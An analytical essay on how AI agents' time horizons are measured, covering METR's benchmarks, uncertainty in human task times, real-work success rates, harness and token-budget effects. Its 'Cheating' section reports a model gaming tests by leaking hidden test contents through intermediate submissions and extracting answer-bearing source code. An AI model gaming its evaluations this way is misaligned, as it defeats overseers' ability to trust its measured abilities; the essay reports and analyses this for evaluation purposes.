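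Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement on 20 November. It adds longer and more open-ended tasks, covers publicly available models and concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

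Two of the judgement tasks come from research. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff rated none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are harder to interpret than a time horizon. A model's designs could improve a lot and all still fall short of "useful", so a count of zero shows the current level but not the trend. The ratings also depend on what METR's researchers happen to need.

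Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the difference. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar pattern in other data. Progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It had not clearly accelerated on WeirdML V2, a test in which models cannot use outside tools, though Epoch AI had little early data for it.

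This limits what the time horizon can show about memory and coordination. More context might help an agent that has lost track of a large program, but it is less clear how it would help a model that designs a poor test despite having everything it needs to design one.

### Too few long tasks

METR's January suite contains 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more. METR timed people completing only 5 of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

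Estimates at the top of the scale are uncertain because there are few long tasks, and fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model completes nearly every task up to 8 hours long, its 50% point depends on a handful of longer tasks. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends much further above its estimate than below it. Its 12-hour estimate, compared with GPT-5's 3.6 hours six months earlier, implies a doubling time of about 3.4 months. The lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, would imply more than 10 months, and the upper end about 6 weeks.

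METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing a new sample of task families (groups of related tasks), then of tasks within each family, then of attempts at each task, and fitting the curve again each time. The interval therefore shows how much the estimate might change with a different set of tasks. Two models that attempted the same tasks can have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better, so the order of the models in the table is more certain than their values.

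A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 shows how sensitive high values are to the fitting method. METR had used a penalised regression, which typically makes the success curve too flat. Its formula for the horizon at any success rate p is

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. The horizon at 90% is then 1 hour, which makes h equal to 9^(1/β) hours. That is 9 hours if β is 1, but 11.5 hours if β is 0.9. A slope only 10% too flat makes the result more than a quarter too high. METR's correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the strongest models in the table are probably a little too high.

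The November update eases the shortage of long tasks but makes the problem of estimated times harder to solve, because timing several engineers on a two-week task takes months of skilled labour and some of them will give up.

### How human times affect the result

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November instead let it vary, depending on how many people had completed the task and how much their times differed, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times could shift the estimates by a factor of 2.3, which alone would put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours.

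METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts, which by itself makes the estimate too low. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed just over 8 hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three would be about 4 hours, roughly 40% higher. Across METR's data, accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

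The doubling time hardly changed, because most errors affect old and new models in the same proportion. One possible exception is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the easy ones. Recent models' horizons depend on the hard tasks, so they would be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on who attempted which task and has asked METR for it. AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis, and the code is public, so others can check it.

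### Cheating

A stronger agent can also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task prohibits. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model revealed the contents of a secret set of tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

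When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and the choice can make the measured time horizon several times longer or shorter. Suppose that in ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, a model passes four without cheating, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and about 57% if they are left out.

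| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 10 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 22 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | 43 hours |

The last column assumes a curve with a β of 0.86. None of the three treatments of cheating is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which is often untrue. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes those in which the model may have cheated because the task was too hard.

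METR says GPT-5.6 Sol's result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats attempts to cheat, and that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Since detection is imperfect, a model that cheats more skilfully would score higher. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning, which makes cheating easier to spot, but OpenAI also had the right to review and approve what METR published.

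### Whether hours are a good scale

Even perfect timing would not settle whether human hours measure difficulty for an AI system. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their starting point was a version of METR's method in which

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t.

Here α is the ability of the AI system, t is the human time and β is the same for every system. The next version replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that can be steep in some places and flat in others. A more elaborate version gives each task its own difficulty, made up of the value of f and adjustments for the task's family and for the individual task. It also accounts for repeated attempts by the same system, which tend to have the same result.

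Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by fitting each one to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. They did this five times. Both new versions had better average scores than the older method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, which fall within the flat part of the curve between 2 and 30 minutes. For some of these systems, the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The analysis changes the estimates for models from 2025 and 2026 much less, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

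Their most surprising result concerns α, a general measure of ability that has no units. Once rescaled to match METR's chart, α was almost identical to METR's series, and closer to it than their improved time horizons were. The overall trend therefore does not depend on the exact relation between time and difficulty. However, the chart may be a good record of ability with only approximate labels in minutes and hours.

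Human completion time may become a less reliable measure of difficulty as tasks get longer. The tasks in the data take people at most about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it barely rises between week-long and month-long tasks, a model could pass through that range very quickly and the chart would show a sudden leap, whereas progress would appear to stall if difficulty rises steeply. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting estimated difficulty against human time whenever a test adds longer tasks, as METR has now done.

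Human time also predicts success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two earlier studies that found only a weak relation between human time and AI success, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A small step on a benchmark can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If this is right, exponential growth in METR's measure does not by itself show how fast general ability is growing.

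### Task length in real work

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for work that the company's own researchers give to agents. It reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI's staff also reported that seemingly finished work could contain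 mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

These numbers are estimates from a company with an interest in making its products look good. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent. If they assign only tasks they expect it to complete, the rates are too high for research work as a whole. The rates also understate how much the agents improved if researchers began assigning harder tasks between March and October.

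A smaller outside test gave broadly similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its general index of AI ability.

### Naam's criticism

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues from such data that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published the same day as METR's update, he estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google, which published similar data when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He also estimates that METR's test would show roughly 9 and 6 hours for current models, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

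Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's real 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. The least accurate forecast was the original AI 2027 scenario, in which agents would by now handle tasks several months long. Naam calculates that it overestimated real task lengths more than 100-fold.

OpenAI's announcement gives success rates rather than time horizons, but the rates allow a rough check. The calculation below places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, and draws the type of curve METR uses through both points.

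| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value for 80% success agrees with Naam's, though the match is partly luck. His figure includes an upward adjustment, and the calculation extrapolates a curve from two points to tasks far shorter than either point describes. Still, the match suggests that the problem he describes is real. At 80% success, OpenAI's agents seem limited to tasks that take humans well under an hour, and this limit hardly changed in seven months.

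The 50% horizon, by contrast, rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is only slightly slower than METR's 131-day trend. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail but remained unreliable on short ones. Whether real progress looks slow therefore depends largely on the success rate used.

### How much of the gap is real

The two measures differ partly because METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI presumably estimates how long its own researchers, who know the code, would take. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applies here, a task that OpenAI records as 16 minutes might be between about 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours on METR's scale.

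Naam acknowledges this difference, but puts it at no more than tenfold and notes that his gaps are larger. However, his figures of 33 and 41 compare real work with projected horizons, not measured ones. He projects METR's horizons from a different index, assuming that every five points on it double the horizon. The highest 80% horizon that METR measured on its old suite was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, a gap that familiarity alone could explain. OpenAI's newer models would probably score higher than Mythos Preview, so some of the gap is likely to remain.

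Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that today's best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means a 50% success rate, his estimate is 14 to 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's data. Familiarity accounts for nearly all of this difference at that success rate.

An 80% horizon also looks so short in real work because nobody could complete some of the tasks as written. Researchers give ambiguous instructions, and tools break. Suppose this spoils 15% of tasks, whatever their length. To reach 80% overall, an agent then has to complete 94% of the rest, because 0.85 × 0.94 ≈ 0.8. With a β of 0.86, this cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would be without the spoiled tasks, while its 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. Benchmark designers remove faulty tasks in advance, which avoids this effect almost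 entirely.

Naam adjusts OpenAI's number for spoiled tasks and says the uncertainty does not change his main conclusions. But his figure of 16 minutes could change substantially if the true share of spoiled tasks were 5 points higher or lower than he assumes.

None of this answers the stronger part of his argument, which is that ambiguous instructions and unreliable tools are part of real work. Employees are expected to deal with them, for instance by asking what an instruction meant. An agent that does well only after someone has cleaned up the task saves less labour than its horizon suggests. METR also uses only tasks that a program can score, and its own results on judgement suggest that models do worse on other tasks.

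Agents can still be useful when their 80% horizon is short. A researcher can give an agent a three-hour task and discard the result if it is wrong. If checking takes 20 minutes and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher spends 20 minutes to save an average of 0.46 × 180 ≈ 83 minutes. OpenAI researchers' use of agents suggests that they consider this worthwhile. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months.

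METR's time horizon and the companies' success rates are therefore compatible. An agent can have a 50% chance of completing a well-specified software task that would take a newcomer a week, and still fail one in five 15-minute jobs from an experienced colleague. The figures support Naam's criticism of AI 2027's original forecast much better than they support his claim that METR's chart is wrong. But the nearly flat 80% horizon is more worrying for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with a long task, because a long task is made of many short ones and the agent has to get nearly all of them right.

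## How much context, memory and coordination contribute to longer tasks

METR's time horizon grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Over the same period, developers lengthened context windows, added compaction and external memory, and gave agents better tools. The growth is hard to divide between the models and the software around them, because the effect of one can depend on the other.

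There is no single correct way to divide progress between the model and the harness, because the harness's contribution can depend on which is upgraded first. Suppose an old model in an old harness has a time horizon of 1 hour. A new harness leaves it at 1 hour, because the model makes fatal mistakes long before it runs out of context. A new model reaches 4 hours in the old harness and 12 hours in the new one. If developers upgrade the harness first, it adds nothing, and the new model accounts for the whole twelvefold gain. If they upgrade the model first, the model contributes a factor of 4 and the harness a factor of 3.

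Researchers can measure what one component adds for one model by running that model on the same tasks with the same token budget and changing only that component. They also have to repeat the unchanged setup, because an agent's results vary from run to run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 percentage points.

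A trend across models cannot separate the effects of context, memory and coordination from the effect of the model itself. A new model often comes with a new harness and a larger budget, and METR chooses a scaffold for each model it tests. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, makes the same point about studies that compare agents running on different models.

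### METR's comparison of harnesses

In February 2026, METR tested whether the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models would give longer time horizons than METR's general ones. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one sub-agent gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Both give the model much more elaborate instructions, such as keeping a to-do list on long tasks, and Claude Code can start sub-agents.

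METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping, the repeated resampling it also uses for its confidence intervals. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages measure how often one harness came out ahead, not by how much, so the comparison could have missed a modest gain.

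METR also checked whether the agents had enough tokens. It had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The original budget probably gave memory features little to do. An agent that adds s tokens per step fills a window of W tokens after W/s steps, by which time it has processed about

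W² / (2s) tokens.

If the whole context is counted again at each call, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step will use about 10 million tokens to fill Opus 4.5's window of 200,000. If METR's budget counts tokens this way, such an agent would use up 8 million tokens before its window was full. The run with 32 million tokens is a better test of compaction, though METR reports only a preliminary result for it.

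The failures METR describes had little to do with memory. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, though there was no user to respond. In one task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People usually supervise Codex and Claude Code as they work, which METR's tests don't allow for.

### Harness swaps and reruns

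*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found large differences in token use between harnesses but small ones in success rate. It tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000.

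Much of that difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's figure averages fewer than 800 tokens per turn, so it probably leaves out most of the text that the harness resends with each call. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals both include cached tokens, differed by a factor of only 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

Liu and Han added the missing control by rerunning the same agent. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a command line and never compacts its context. On the 45 hardest software problems in their set, two runs with the same model and harness typically had different results on about 13% of the problems. The figure was also about 13% when only the harness changed, and about 26% when only the model changed. No harness was best for every model.

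Some harnesses did work poorly with particular models. On a larger set of 445 problems, OpenCode's solve rate with Qwen3.8-27B was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, probably because some of the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode's solve rate on the hard problems was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's.

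Liu and Han's most direct evidence about progress over time is a smaller check. Running in the current version of Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved about 35 of the 45 hard problems, and using a version from a year earlier changed the result by at most one problem. They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness, tested with a fixed model, brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled token use. On software problems of this size, a year of work on harnesses seems to have added very little to what a given model could solve.

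Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger effects on questions for general assistants. He compared a plain loop with two scaffolds that separate planning from action. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 points excluding attempts affected by a software fault, and by 14 points including them. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most on these questions.

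That result is hard to interpret because the plain loop used a different web tool from the other two designs. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the reasoning it would otherwise do, so the gain could be smaller in normal use.

### Larger token budgets

Experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, seem to contradict METR's result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

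The token budget also affected the measured rate of progress. AISI had estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. AISI gives no doubling time for the larger budget, but it would be about 2.9 months (4.7 divided by 1.6) if the 4.7-month rate also applied to the past year's models alone.

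The gain cannot all be credited to the number of tokens, because McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) combined larger budgets with two other changes in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The harness compacted the context whenever it exceeded 130,000 tokens, and an agent could submit up to 999 answers. In a very similar setup for the cyber tasks, agents received feedback on whether they had succeeded, which signalled them to continue after a wrong answer.

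Compaction probably mattered little with the budget of 2.5 million tokens and was essential with the budget of 50 million. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent rereads its whole context every time, the context reaches 130,000 tokens after the agent has processed about 4.2 million. The smaller budget would run out before then, but an agent could not use most of the larger one without compaction. The rise from 2 to 14 hours therefore reflects the combined effect of the larger budget and compaction.

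McFadyen and colleagues applied the same three changes to other kinds of tasks. The table shows the average gain from increasing the budget beyond the largest that other evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
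| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software fit METR's finding, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest larger budgets may not help with every software task. But the software budgets less than doubled, while the FrontierMath budget grew tenfold, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget. AISI reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result also covers only 12 problems.

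Whether an agent can detect that it has failed may be a better explanation than the subject. More tokens help an agent that can recognize a wrong answer and try something else. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. A coding agent that treats its task as finished may stop with most of its budget unused.

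### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent effect of context management comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. Models are scored on how many levels they complete and how efficiently they do so compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

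ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses OpenAI's compaction when the history gets long. If Astra works out what a switch does, it can therefore continue from that reasoning even if it didn't note it down.

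The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the next table compares the harnesses at equal settings. It includes an earlier experiment from July, reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

| Model and games | Standard harness (%) | Retained reasoning and compaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 |
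| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, maximum reasoning | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, high reasoning | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, low reasoning | 17.5 | 98.0 |

The model and the harness both made a large difference. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra at maximum reasoning. Astra scored 49 points higher than Sol in the standard harness and 60 points higher in the harness with retained reasoning and compaction. The two models played different sets of games, so comparisons between them are rough.

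Neither company published a score with only one of the two features switched on, so compaction's contribution is unclear. In OpenAI's July experiment, the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every move. This is more like an agent losing its notes than one only having a short context window.

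OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and argues that tests should use them too. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and thinks a future general intelligence should manage without special support. Both positions are reasonable, because 62.7% better reflects what Astra can do with a minimal record of its past, and the higher score is closer to what customers get.

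Tools can have a similar effect. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using its harness, which let the model run commands and search files, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a program that searches for a solution does some of the work the games are meant to test.

### When the harness makes a difference

Memory features may help only when a task outgrows the context window. Two experiments tested this by shrinking the window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a harness with interchangeable parts. One version had no context management, so an attempt ended when the window was full. The others deleted old tool results, summarised the history or did both. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared an agent that stopped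 when its window was full with one whose harness shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent kept repeating itself.

| Study | Window (tokens) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 32,000 | 35.7 |
| Fan and colleagues | 64,000 | 15.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | 96,000 | 5.5 |
| Fan and colleagues | 128,000 | 2.7 |
| Lewis | 20,480 | 17.2 |
| Lewis | 43,008 | 6.5 |
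| Lewis | 262,144 | −0.6 |

In both studies, the gain from context management almost disappears once the window is large enough. Fan and colleagues found that agents without it ran out of context in 78.7% of attempts with the smallest window and 8.7% with the largest, so most of the benefit came from letting the agent keep working. A larger window can do this too. The largest model solved 55.6% of the problems with full context management in a 32,000-token window, and 59.8% without any in a 128,000-token window.

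The harness's share of the improvement also varies with the model. At the smallest window size, 32,000 tokens, context management added about 12 points for the weakest model in one family and 48 for the strongest. A strong model gains more from being allowed to continue because it is more likely to finish the task.

These experiments used short problems in artificially small windows, so they are only indirect evidence about week-long tasks in windows of 1 million tokens. Comparing against an agent that stops when its window is full also makes any form of context management look good. Running out of context does not always turn a success into a failure. In Liu and Han's tests, 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent overflowed the window, mostly on problems that the same model also failed in the other two harnesses.

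A second possibility is that training teaches models to do what harnesses once did for them. For example, Anthropic stopped resetting the context when Opus 4.5 no longer tended to wrap up its work early. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when models kept an explicit plan up to date. Keeping a plan raised the weakest model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 11.6 points but slightly lowered the rates of the two strongest, while cutting their costs by about 30%.

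Training can make advice such as "make a plan" or "don't stop early" unnecessary, but it cannot give a model information that the harness has deleted. Astra, which is far stronger than Sol, still lost 36 points without its earlier reasoning. Training may also make a model more dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points in another.

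Together, the two ideas explain most of the evidence. Claude Code added little in METR's test because most attempts probably fitted in the window and Opus 4.5 needed little advice. Compaction mattered in AISI's longest runs because they could not have continued without it. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit too if the model is limited by how much of its past the harness lets it see, regardless of window size.

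Some results do not fit, most importantly Starace's gains with Opus 4.7, though the different tools and missing reasoning weaken this evidence. In Lewis's wide-window test on FeatureBench, which asks agents to add features to software, the managed agent still passed 30.7% of the required tests, compared with 23.9% for the other agent. However, each agent completely solved only 5 of the 183 tasks, and the two came from different stages of the harness's development.

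Better experiments could refute either idea. The first would be wrong if one harness's memory features kept raising success across several models on tasks that never fill the window, by more than the variation between reruns. It would also be wrong if agents that lose old material did as well as agents that keep it, on tasks that need that material. The second idea, that training absorbs the benefit of plans and reminders, would be wrong if that benefit did not shrink in newer models. Researchers could test this by running several generations of models in both a plain loop and a harness that supplies plans and reminders.

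### What a longer horizon costs

The choice of harness can change an agent's cost even when it doesn't change its success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved problem in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average cost per attempt differed by only 8% between the cheapest and most expensive harness. A harness with shorter instructions was not always cheaper. Mini-SWE-agent's instructions take up 800 tokens and Claude Code's 16,600, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens overall in mini-SWE-agent, where it needed 141 steps compared with 104 in Claude Code.

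On ARC-AGI-3, better memory improved the score and reduced the cost. Astra's run at maximum reasoning cost $26,098 in the standard harness and $17,332 in one that retained reasoning and used compaction. Across games solved in both harnesses, these changes cut token use by 49%, partly because the model did not have to keep working out the same rules.

Toby Ord has argued that the tokens an agent uses must grow faster than its time horizon, and there are good reasons to expect this. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens used without compaction and roughly doubles them with it. An agent also has to check and retry more to keep the same success rate on a longer task.

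AISI's cyber results support Ord's point for a given generation of models. A budget 20 times as large made the horizon only 7 times as long, so the budget per hour of horizon rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. If the relation between these two points is a power law, doubling the horizon takes

2^(ln 20 / ln 7) ≈ 2.9

times as many tokens. For another recent model, whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range, the factor is about 3.2.

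AISI's figures for single tasks are less clear. It compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that tokens rise with time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At those values, a task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, which would not support Ord. But AISI also says that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and week-long work takes billions. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so a thousandfold increase in tokens implies an exponent of about 1.9. AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

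Agent attempts still cost little compared with skilled labour. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, is a more useful measure. It is high with a very small token budget because few attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

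Making each attempt cheaper can also lengthen the horizon. On AISI's cyber tasks, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.6, so a harness that did the same work with half the tokens could let a user afford tasks about 1.6 times as long for the same money. On software tasks where extra tokens no longer help, the same harness would only save money.
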